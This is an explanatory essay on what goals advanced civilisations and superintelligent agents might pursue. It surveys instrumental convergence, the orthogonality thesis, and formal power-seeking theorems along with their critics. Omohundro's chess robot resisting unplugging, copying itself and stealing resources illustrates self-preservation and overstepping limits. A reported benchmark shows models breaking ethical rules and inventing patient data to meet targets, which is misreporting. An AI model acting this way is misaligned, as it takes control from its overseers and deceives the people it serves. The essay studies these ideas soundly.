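# What goals long-lived intelligent civilisations would pursue after a technological singularity

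## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A technological singularity is a period in which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and technology advances faster than humans can follow. Philosophers, computer scientists and astronomers have asked what intelligent beings would want long after such a period, when their technology is close to physical limits. These beings might be artificial minds, descendants of humans, or civilisations that arose around other stars. The closer a civilisation's technology gets to those limits, the more its behaviour depends on its goals rather than on what it is able to do.

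### The singularity

The statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He called a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could design one better still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

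The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), split the argument into premises that a critic can deny one at a time: artificial intelligence will match humans, systems beyond the human level will follow soon after, and systems far beyond that level will follow those. He qualified each with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, active prevention, or disinclination to build the next machine, which is already a matter of goals. He also described a "speed explosion". If computing speed doubles with every two years of work as the designers experience it, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they design, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Physics rules that out, but Chalmers thinks the arguments still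 give some reason to expect speed and intelligence to increase towards the limits physics allows, and he doubts that human brains are near them.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced the term "singularity" in 1983 and popularised it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He saw several routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters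 Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll from that spring on a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave 2050, assuming it comes this century.

Vinge described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded". Taken literally, that would make it hopeless to ask what anyone would want afterwards, but Vinge did not apply it quite so strictly. In the same essay he reasoned that a post-human world would still have plenty of uses for minds of roughly human ability, for instance as components of larger minds, and that some of these minds would have a narrow dedication that people today would regard as madness. He based this guess on what would be useful to the larger minds, without claiming to follow their thoughts. Most later attempts to predict post-singularity goals use a similar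 method.

### Whose goals

"Civilisation" can mean one mind that dominates everything within its reach, many minds that coordinate well enough to act as a unit, or many groups that compete with no authority above them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for both a dominant mind and a coordinated civilisation. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton, and Bostrom also counts the case in which all advanced cultures come to accept the same values. A singleton may contain an enormous variety of agents with different goals, as a liberal state does. Its defining feature is the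 ability to solve coordination problems on the scale of its whole world. Several could exist in the universe at once if they are too far apart to affect each other.

Without a singleton, outcomes that nobody wanted can occur on a vast scale. Bostrom's example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which rival colonists burn up the common resources of space as they race outwards. An observer who inferred from the burnt-out region that its inhabitants wanted to burn it would be wrong.

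Whether a civilisation has goals depends on whether it is an agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agents, discussed in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), requires three things of any agent: states that represent the world (beliefs), states that motivate it (desires or preferences), and a capacity to process both and act on them. They think that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can meet this test. In a galaxy of competing colonies, each colony may have goals, but the galaxy has none because no process pools the colonies' beliefs and desires and acts on the result.

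Working institutions are not always enough either. Suppose a parliament with three equal factions must decide what to do with a galaxy. The first faction ranks pleasure first, then gardens, then computation. The second ranks gardens first, then computation, then pleasure. The third ranks computation first, then pleasure, then gardens. In pairwise votes, pleasure beats gardens, gardens beat computation, and computation beats pleasure, each by two to one. Every faction has a clear order of preference, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so what the parliament builds depends on who sets the agenda. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, known since the eighteenth century, and more intelligent members would not remove it.

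Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that software minds could copy themselves, swap memories and rebuild their own personalities, so a population of them might look more like a "functional soup" than a society of persons. He suggests that for some purposes it would make more sense to distinguish its agents by their final values than by their bodies or memories. If so, asking what goals a civilisation has and asking how many agents it contains may be nearly the same question.

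### Goals, utility and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve another goal. For example, a civilisation might have living planets as a final goal, and a giant sunshade as an instrumental goal because it would protect those planets as their star grows brighter.

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how strongly an agent prefers it: the planet-lovers might give 0 to a galaxy with no living planets, 1 to a galaxy with one and 3 to a galaxy with three. Agents rarely know for certain what their acts will lead to, which is why decision theorists work with expected utility. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines it as a weighted average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, where each weight is the probability that the act leads to that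 outcome. For an act a with possible outcomes o,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o).

A plan that is sure to save one planet scores 1. A plan with an even chance of saving three planets or none scores ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the gamble.

Much of the theory about post-singularity agents assumes that they maximise something in this way, but an agent need not. The deadlocked parliament has no utility function, because its preferences among the three options form a cycle and no three numbers can be ranked in a cycle. Even for a single mind, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Unbounded value seems especially difficult for an agent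 that controls a galaxy, which could face gambles where a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweighs everything else it cares about.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, an agent's intelligence does not settle what it wants. In one of Bostrom's examples, a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a search for good plans can serve any goal.

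Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complex goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He also separates the thesis from claims about rationality in a richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except that he is indifferent to those on future Tuesdays. The man would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, noting only that the man might be an excellent planner. Similarly, he argues that even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, a powerful planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

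*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects this separation as highly unrealistic. It argues that classical decision theory assumes knowledge and values are independent, but that evolved intelligence is value-laden, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

This seems right about organisms, and Bostrom partly agrees. He would not be surprised if an alien cared about food, injury and offspring, or, if it came from a social species, about free-riders and its own reputation. The objection is weaker against machines, which need not share that history, and it does not apply to a claim about which minds are possible. The orthogonality thesis is a claim of that kind, so it does not predict which goals are common among actual civilisations, which could depend heavily on how minds come into being. *Will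 artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) rightly concludes from the thesis only that building a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the objective moral good.

### Some long-run aims

What might the goals be, concretely? Anders Sandberg, who studies the far future and the physical limits on it, gives a list in *What kinds of grand futures are there?*:

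- survival, in which humanity lasts as long as it can in some form
- a modest idyll, in which people lead good lives with meaningful social ties, perhaps close to perfect justice, and do nothing very weird
- gardening, in which humanity keeps the biosphere of Earth and possibly other planets from crashing, and may spread life elsewhere
- happiness, meaning extreme states of bliss, enjoyed at home or spread far and wide
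- abolishing suffering, for humans alone or for every suffering being in the universe, without losing the good states of mind
- posthumanity, in which humans turn themselves into better or more diverse forms, with modes of existence that are closed to humans now
- deep thought, the pursuit of science, philosophy and culture far beyond what anyone can currently conceive
- creativity, in which humanity plays with the universe and makes new things for their own sake.

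A civilisation can combine these aims, and Sandberg expects real civilisations to have mixed motives and sub-groups. Groups that disagree could also trade. For example, those who want to stay might keep an idyllic Earth while expansionists go elsewhere, or patient groups might give up the era when stars shine in exchange for the cold era after it.

What a civilisation does with matter depends heavily on its goal. Sandberg thinks that a civilisation bent on maximising happiness may race to convert as much matter as possible into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure. One bent on deep thought may instead want to pull whole galaxies together into permanent clusters filled with computation. He does not explain the difference, but communication is a plausible reason. Hedonium would produce just as much pleasure in isolation, so it could stay wherever the matter already was. Thinkers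 who want to build on each other's results need to be close together, because news would take a billion years to cross an intergalactic civilisation, as Sandberg told 80,000 Hours in an interview about his book on the subject.

Other goals need few resources. In the same interview, Sandberg described a humanity that has turned itself into software and runs indefinitely on solar panels covering part of the Sahara. He doubted that this would be stable, since sooner or later somebody would ask about space. Its stability depends on who decides as well as what they want. A singleton could hold everyone to this arrangement, but if groups decide independently, a single group that wants to leave is enough to end it.

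Sandberg's list is a limited guide to what civilisations would do. It was meant to cover good futures for humanity, so it omits goals such as counting grains of sand. He is also sure that it leaves things out, and suspects that new kinds of minds might discover values as far beyond justice as justice is beyond anything that mattered to primordial slime.

### How anyone could predict the answer

Humanity is the only known technological civilisation, and it has not gone through a singularity. Nobody can survey or experiment on a civilisation that has, so all predictions about its goals have to be indirect.

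Bostrom describes three ways to predict an agent's goals. If competent designers gave the agent a goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. And if some instrumental goals serve almost any final goal, we can expect an agent to pursue them even if we don't know its final goal. The first two methods tell us most about the first generation of agents. Later generations are harder to predict because ultraintelligent machines would design them all. Good had already asked of these machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

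A forecast over very long times has to rest on something that outlasts the first designers. One candidate is the means that many different goals share. Bostrom thinks these become a better guide as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what its goals require. That is nearly the reverse of Vinge's view. Another candidate is persistence. If agents and institutions keep the goals they start with, we could learn about a civilisation's distant future from its early history. Selection might instead determine which goals prevail, as the groups whose goals lead them to spread come to hold most of the matter, whether or not anyone would have chosen that result. Moral reflection could bring civilisations with different histories to the same conclusions, but it requires goals that can still change, which conflicts with persistence. Physical limits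 apply whatever the goal is. Matter and energy within reach are finite and no signal outruns light, so these limits would constrain some aims, while others would be satisfied long before reaching them.

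## Why agents with different goals might seek the same means

In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned a conference that even a robot designed only to play chess could be dangerous. He said it would resist attempts to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. In the edited transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), staying on serves the robot's goal because it can't play chess when it is turned off. The argument does not assume that the robot loves life or wealth.

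*Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. For example, people have no drive to file tax returns, but filing them avoids trouble that would interfere with most other plans. A more neutral term is "convergent instrumental goal", which means a goal that is useful as a means to a very wide range of final goals.

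In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later stated each drive as a single conditional. For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, then you should try to get more resources. Most of the dispute is about whether "would help" implies "should try".

### Bostrom's five candidates

Bostrom lists five convergent instrumental goals: survival, goal preservation, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

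Any agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to survive, even if it places no value on its own life, because it can then keep acting to make success more likely. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects such an agent to store its data redundantly, spread it over many places and make copies of itself. Losing one copy would then matter less. Each copy would still have some reason to protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

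An agent also has reason to preserve its present final goals, because it is more likely to work towards them in future if it still has them. Bostrom thinks that for software agents this is more fundamental than survival, since a successor with the same goals could pursue them just as well.

Better cognition leads to better decisions, which help with nearly any goal. But an agent with reliable advisers may not need much intelligence of its own, and thinking uses time and energy. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain. He also doubts that agents need to be perfectly consistent. An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose it money, but only if someone clever enough offers them. A singleton has no serious rivals, so it would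 have little to fear from such bets.

Better technology gives an agent more of what it values from the same inputs, so whether a technology is better depends on the agent's values. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods may have had good reasons to oppose the machines. Even a singleton might refuse to develop a technology that could help rebels, or one that its final values forbid.

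With mature technology, a civilisation can turn matter and energy into almost anything, including computers, living things, backups and defences. Getting more matter and energy would also take little effort. Bostrom's main example is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs and copies itself. One successful launch could begin to settle a large part of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little use.

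### Three civilisations

Suppose three civilisations live around neighbouring stars. One tends biospheres, one maximises happiness and one proves theorems. All three have reason to deflect large asteroids, guard against attack, bring up successors who share their aims, and capture more of their stars' light. An astronomer who could see only their solar collectors could not tell which civilisation had which goal.

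The three differ in what they do with the energy and in how much of each means they want. The gardeners need living planets intact, so they can mine only dead ones. The other two have no reason to spare a biosphere unless it is useful to them. Both would value a machine for taking planets apart, while the gardeners might prefer that nobody had one.

They also differ over cognition. Once the happiness-maximisers have found the best design for hedonium, any matter they use for thinking could be producing pleasure instead, so they might dismantle most of their own intellect, as the sea squirt does. The theorem-provers would never do this, because thinking is how they achieve their final goal.

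Seeking the same means can make these civilisations rivals, even though their final goals do not conflict directly. A proof does not damage a meadow, but if all three civilisations can reach the same uninhabited star, each has a use for its output, and they cannot all have all of it.

### Long lives and short errands

None of these three goals has an end date, which makes the argument much stronger. Omohundro points out that improving efficiency uses resources once but brings benefits for the rest of an agent's life. Suppose the theorem-provers can give up 1,000 theorems now to build better computers, which will yield one extra theorem a year. They can expect a net loss of 900 theorems over a lifetime of a century, but a net gain of 999,000 over a lifetime of a million years.

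This sum values a theorem in the distant future as much as one today, but an agent that discounts the future values a benefit less the later it comes. At a discount rate of r per year, one extra theorem every year for ever is worth 1/r theorems today. At 1 per cent that is 100, so the theorem-provers would not give up 1,000 theorems today in exchange, however long they expected to live, but at 0.01 per cent it is 10,000, so they would.

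Bostrom notes that discounting need not halt an expansion already under way. The resources gained by a probe launched a hundred million years from now are worth almost nothing today, but so are the resources needed to launch it. A very high discount rate could still prevent a civilisation from developing the probes at all. Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose formal work links power to keeping options open, similarly limit their conjecture to agents that hardly discount the future. They expect optimal behaviour for such agents to involve gathering resources at other agents' expense (quoted in Thorstad 2026, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*).

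The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes the opposite case, a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Improving its own mind, inventing new technology or hoarding resources would only delay the milk. The time span of the goal matters more here than the lifespan of the agent. A machine that ran for a million years but cared each day only about that day's milk would have no reason to prepare for the next day's errand.

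Long-lived civilisations could in principle be like that machine, but it seems unlikely that many are. A civilisation that cares only about the near future has little reason to protect itself against distant dangers, so the civilisations that last may well be those that care about the distant future.

### Useful things that agents do not pursue

Even a patient agent does not go after everything that would help it. Bostrom's own statement of the thesis moves from what would increase an agent's chances of success to what agents are likely to pursue, and joins the two with the word "implying". The philosopher David Thorstad separates them and adds a stronger claim:

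- **Goal Realization:** there are several things that would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

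Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Gallow gives an example that does not depend on moral scruples. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, because the money is worth less to him than the time it would take and he would probably fail.

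Suppose the gardeners are considering a campaign with a 10 per cent chance of winning them five more living planets. They would lose one living planet whether or not it succeeded. If each planet counts equally, the expected gain is 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5 planets, so they should stay at home, even though they would be better off with the five planets.

One reply is that superintelligent agents would face much lower costs than humans do. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires. That seems right about costs such as a broken promise, or time away from an absorbing calculation. It is less convincing about fuel and labour, because better technology would reduce how much of them nearly any agent needs. A better strategist might also raise the gardeners' chance of success to 30 per cent, which would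 make the expected gain +0.5. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* likewise finds that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires that the agent has little to lose and also cares too little about those who stand in its way. Some authors expect this to happen by accident. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, that gives every living person tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which he admitted was far from the best model, and it refused on moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that advanced systems would not read their instructions so crudely. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve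 newer models, when given performance targets that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules, broke the rules in 0 to 62.8 per cent of runs and often judged their own conduct unethical afterwards. So a model can understand a moral rule and break it anyway. However, the violations were acts such as inventing patient data, which is far from disempowering humanity.

### What it takes to promote a goal

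In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin questions whether pursuing vast resources would promote most goals. An action seems to promote a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Sharadin shows that the obvious baseline, the agent doing nothing, fails in the case of Artie, who will get a job at Princeton only if he does nothing more about his application. Doing nothing is the way for Artie to get the job, but it cannot make success more likely than doing nothing would.

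Sharadin's solution is always to compare one action with another. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if and only if

P(G | A) > P(G | B).

Agents will rarely have to choose between pursuing extreme amounts of resources and pursuing none. More often, they will choose between extreme and moderate amounts. Pursuing extreme amounts would promote almost any goal better than pursuing none, but for many goals it is no better than pursuing moderate amounts. If you want to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, one dollar is as good as a million. If you want to be middle-class, extreme wealth would prevent it.

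Sharadin also considers another account, in which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. Counting a grain of sand brings an agent closer to having counted all the sand on a beach, but stockpiling energy does not. Taken alone, this account rules out too much. Buying seeds would not promote the goal of having a garden, because the ground would still be bare. Sharadin notes that the account's supporters usually allow that raising the probability of success also promotes a goal, which brings back the question of what to compare.

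The hardest cases for Sharadin are open-ended goals, such as calculating ever more digits of pi. He replies that nobody has shown that most superintelligent agents would have such goals. He also argues that even for agents that did, trying to get extreme resources might not help, even if having them would, because the attempt is harder than a modest one and can fail in worse ways.

I would put the theorem-provers on Bostrom's side of this argument and the gum-buyer on Sharadin's.

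 Two stars can power more computers than one, so for the theorem-provers the only open question is the price of the second star.

### The defenders' reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the thesis in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that drivers have many different destinations, but almost all of them have to stop for fuel at some point. They expect a superintelligence to have a great many strange goals at once, and they base their answer to examples like the stick of gum on this.

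A goal is satiable if limited resources can fully or almost fully meet it. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* gives the human need for oxygen as an example. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone keeps a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters. The wish to make the world better is much harder to satisfy. Someone with both preferences will always have a use for more resources, so one insatiable goal makes the whole set insatiable.

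They add that even a satiable goal can leave an agent with more to do. An agent that wanted only to paint one car red could use extra energy to make sure the car was red, and then to defend it from ever being painted blue. Bostrom gives similar examples. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it has made them properly. A civilisation that cares only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to protect it and to compute better ways of running it.

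In Bostrom's paperclip case, the agent keeps checking only if it has nothing better to do and getting the extra resources has no relevant downside. This condition matters because the ten-thousandth check adds almost nothing, so even a very weak competing preference would be enough to stop the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the messier an agent's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one is hard to satisfy. But messier goals are also more likely to include one that counts against taking everything, as fairness does in Thorstad's bank example.

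Such a preference would have to be fairly strong. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people care about chimpanzees and try to protect them, yet chimpanzees are endangered, largely because people also want land and wood. Having plenty of land elsewhere does not save the chimpanzees' forests, since people can use both. The gardeners would have a reason to spare an inhabited planet because they value living worlds. The theorem-provers would need another goal that they valued more than all the theorems they could prove with that planet's matter.

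## Theorems on keeping options open

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves a general version of the condition under which the theorem-provers would spare an inhabited planet.

### A universe divided into regions

In their model the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At each time step the agent shares out its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The actions open to it in a region depend on the resources it puts there, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. Resources include machines and techniques as well as matter and energy. When the agent finally halts, its utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states:

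U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent follows whichever feasible plan makes this sum largest. It is indifferent to a region if all of that region's states have the same utility. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields more, as solar panels repay the energy it took to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems:

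- Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some best plan leaves idle. Then at least one best plan takes resources from the region.
- If those resources would also pay for a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
- The same is true of an agent that does care about the region, provided that the improvement elsewhere is larger than the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states.

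For example, suppose the theorem-provers value the best state of an inhabited planet at 10 theorems more than its worst state. If the planet's resources would add 1,000 theorems elsewhere, every best plan takes something from the planet. If the difference between the two states were 10,000 instead of 10, the third theorem would no longer apply.

The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes at least one action that produces resources, which could be as small as putting a solar panel on a barren hill. The action could even be a purchase, since Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to trade with a region's inhabitants whenever trade yields more than force.

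In their toy example, the Bit Universe, an agent destroys a pattern its neighbours like whether or not it cares about their region. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently leaves a useless X, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and gives each region a weight for how much the 1s there count. Suppose its home region reads 0 0 0 and has weight 1, while its neighbours' region reads 1 0 1, which is how they like it. If the neighbours' region has weight 0, the agent burns all three bits there and uses the energy to turn its home into 1 1 1. If that region has weight 2, the agent values 1s there more than at home, so it burns two of its own bits, spends one unit on turning the neighbours' row into 1 1 1, and spends the other on turning its last home bit into a 1.

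These results depend on several assumptions. Extra resources never harm the agent, because it can leave them unused. Only the final state matters, not how long the agent takes or how it gets there, so the results don't apply to urgent errands like the quart of milk, or to a civilisation that wants never to have robbed anyone. The agent always finds the best plan, however hard that is to compute. It can also predict what any other agents will do, so the model is of little use for studying wars between equals.

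Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds it unsurprising that agents exploit what they don't care about. He gives the example of coffee beans, whose welfare matters little to him and which he grinds up every morning. He adds that the weights come from outside the model, so if designers gave the human region a large weight, the agent would move resources into it. A large weight isn't enough if the agent values the wrong things about a region, as the neighbours who ended up with 1 1 1 illustrate. But the theorems don't establish whether an agent would value the wrong things, since that depends on its goals.

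As with the chimpanzees' forests, plentiful energy elsewhere does not protect a planet if exploiting it yields more than it uses up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that each square metre of the Earth's land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

### Power in a Markov decision process

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice, instead of regions and resources. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action. A reward function R, which takes the place of a final goal, gives each state a number that the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

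The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now. A discount rate of 1 per cent per step corresponds to γ = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the largest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from state s.

Power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, so Turner and colleagues average the optimal value over many reward functions:

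Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

E is the average over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. An agent that received a reward of 1 at every later step would collect γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives 1.

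Suppose an agent is in a hall with two doors. Door A opens into a room that leads to one end state, and door B opens into a room that leads to three. The agent stays forever in the first end state it reaches. The hall and the rooms give no reward, and each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

All four end states are equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind door B with probability 3/4. With only one end state behind door A, the expected reward there is 0.5. Behind door B the agent can take the best of three. The probability that all three rewards are below x is x³, so the expected value of the highest is

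∫₀¹ (1 − x³) dx = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

The room behind A therefore has a Power of 0.5, and the room behind B a Power of 0.75.

### The two theorems

The theorems extend this comparison to rewards that are neither uniform nor independent. Let F(s) be the set of futures open to an agent in state s. A future is a list of how often the agent would visit each state under some policy, with later visits discounted. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every future in F(s′) into a future in F(s). In the hall, swapping A's room with B's room, and A's end state with one of B's end states, turns A's only future into one of B's three.

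Turner and colleagues also define "most". Any probability distribution over reward functions has a set of versions, each made by shuffling which states get which rewards. "X ≥most Y" means that, for every distribution, X is larger than Y on at least as many of these versions as Y is larger than X.

**States with more options tend to have more power.** If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then for every γ

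Power(s, γ) ≥most Power(s′, γ).

**Keeping more options open tends to be optimal.** Let P(s, a, γ) be the probability that action a is optimal in state s. Suppose the futures that begin with action a contain a copy of those that begin with action a′, and the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these two actions now. Then

P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ).

The proofs work by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes door A strictly better, exchanging the rewards of A's states with those of their counterparts behind door B produces a reward function that makes B strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the exchange, so at least as many reward functions favour B as favour A.

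The paper's main example has a left room, a right room and a shutdown state, and the agent cannot leave any of them once it enters. Each room has two states. The agent can stay in either state of the right room, but only in the lower state of the left room. If it prefers the left room's upper state, it has to keep going back and forth. With independent uniform rewards, Power is 1/2 in shutdown and 2/3 in either state of the right room. In the left room's lower state it is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.58 for a very patient agent (γ close to 1).

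The second theorem covers the choice between right and left. For shutdown, Turner and colleagues have a further result, which applies to agents that care only about their average reward over an endless future. Such agents tend to end up where there are more states to settle in, and so to avoid a single state with no way out. For example, if Pac-Man kept its rules but its states were scored arbitrarily, it would usually still be optimal not to die, because "game over" is one state and survival leads to thousands.

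When there are few options, the tendency is weaker than the word "tend" suggests. If rewards are independent and uniform and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, going right is the most common best choice, but it is best for less than half of goals. The probability is about 47 per cent for going right, 29 per cent for going left and 24 per cent for shutting down.

An action that leads to less power can still be the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a Power of 3/4 and another to a state with a Power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because Power depends on how well an agent does on average across goals, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on how many goals it is best for.

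### What Thorstad's objections defeat

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but objects to "premise shifting". He argues that the theorems concern open options and shutdown, while the feared conclusion is that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Resistance to shutdown makes a dangerous agent harder to stop, but it does not show that the agent is dangerous. Power, as the formula defines it, is only how well placed an agent is to get what it wants, even if what it wants is to save the whales.

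This means the theorems can't be used to prove Turner and colleagues' conjecture that patient agents will gather resources at others' expense, but it doesn't affect the weaker claim about keeping options open. Thorstad notes that Gallow finds a similar tendency by other means but doubts whether disempowering humans would keep options open, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

The Dreamland problem is an objection to counting states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of both rooms, so by the second theorem most reward functions favour going there.

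Suppose the hall has a third door, which leads to a Dreamland of 1,000 states. If each has an independent reward, the best of all 1,004 states is in Dreamland with probability 1,000/1,004, or 99.6 per cent. If the agent values all sheep-counting equally, the 1,000 states share a single reward, and the probability falls to 1/5.

Both answers are a problem for the view that agents will resist shutdown. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers could make them harmless by telling them about it. If agents would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, then the number of states in an option does not determine how attractive it is, so it no longer matters that shutdown is only one state.

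The count can also change without the agent being able to go anywhere new. Suppose the description of each state includes a log of every button the agent has pressed, even buttons that do nothing. Every state then leads to an equally large tree of futures, and if rewards are independent, all states have the same Power.

So applying these theorems requires a reason to count states one way rather than another, and an agent's goals can supply one. The theorem-provers would prove no more theorems in Dreamland than if they were shut down, so they would avoid both, however many kinds of sheep-counting Dreamland offered. Their goals, rather than the number of states, give us good reason to expect them to stay active.

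The objection from permuted goals is that shuffling an agent's values doesn't show how the agent is likely to act. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to shuffle the four numbers, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. Nobody would conclude that this person has a 75 per cent chance of committing a crime, because people act on the values they have. Thorstad argues that a decent person could not easily have ended up with the shuffled values, and he thinks the same of a superintelligent agent with a moderate ability to learn morality.

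This defeats the inference from "most shuffled goals favour power" to "this agent will probably seek power". Anyone defending the inference would have to show that the process that produced the agent could easily have given it one of the other goals. Thorstad may overestimate how reliable such processes are, since the language models in the last section broke rules they understood.

### Later theorems and Turner's doubts

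The best reply to all this, I think, treats the count as a starting point that evidence can overturn.

In the hall, the odds are 3 to 1 that an unknown goal favours door B. Suppose we then learn something about the agent's origins that is 30 times as likely if its goal favours A as if it favours B. The odds become 10 to 1 in favour of A. With 3,000 end states behind B, the same evidence would leave odds of 100 to 1 in favour of B. So when nearly all the options lie on one side, designers have to aim very accurately to get an agent that chooses the other. Turner and colleagues similarly note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The reply still needs a sensible way to count the options, and Dreamland shows how much the conclusion depends on that count.

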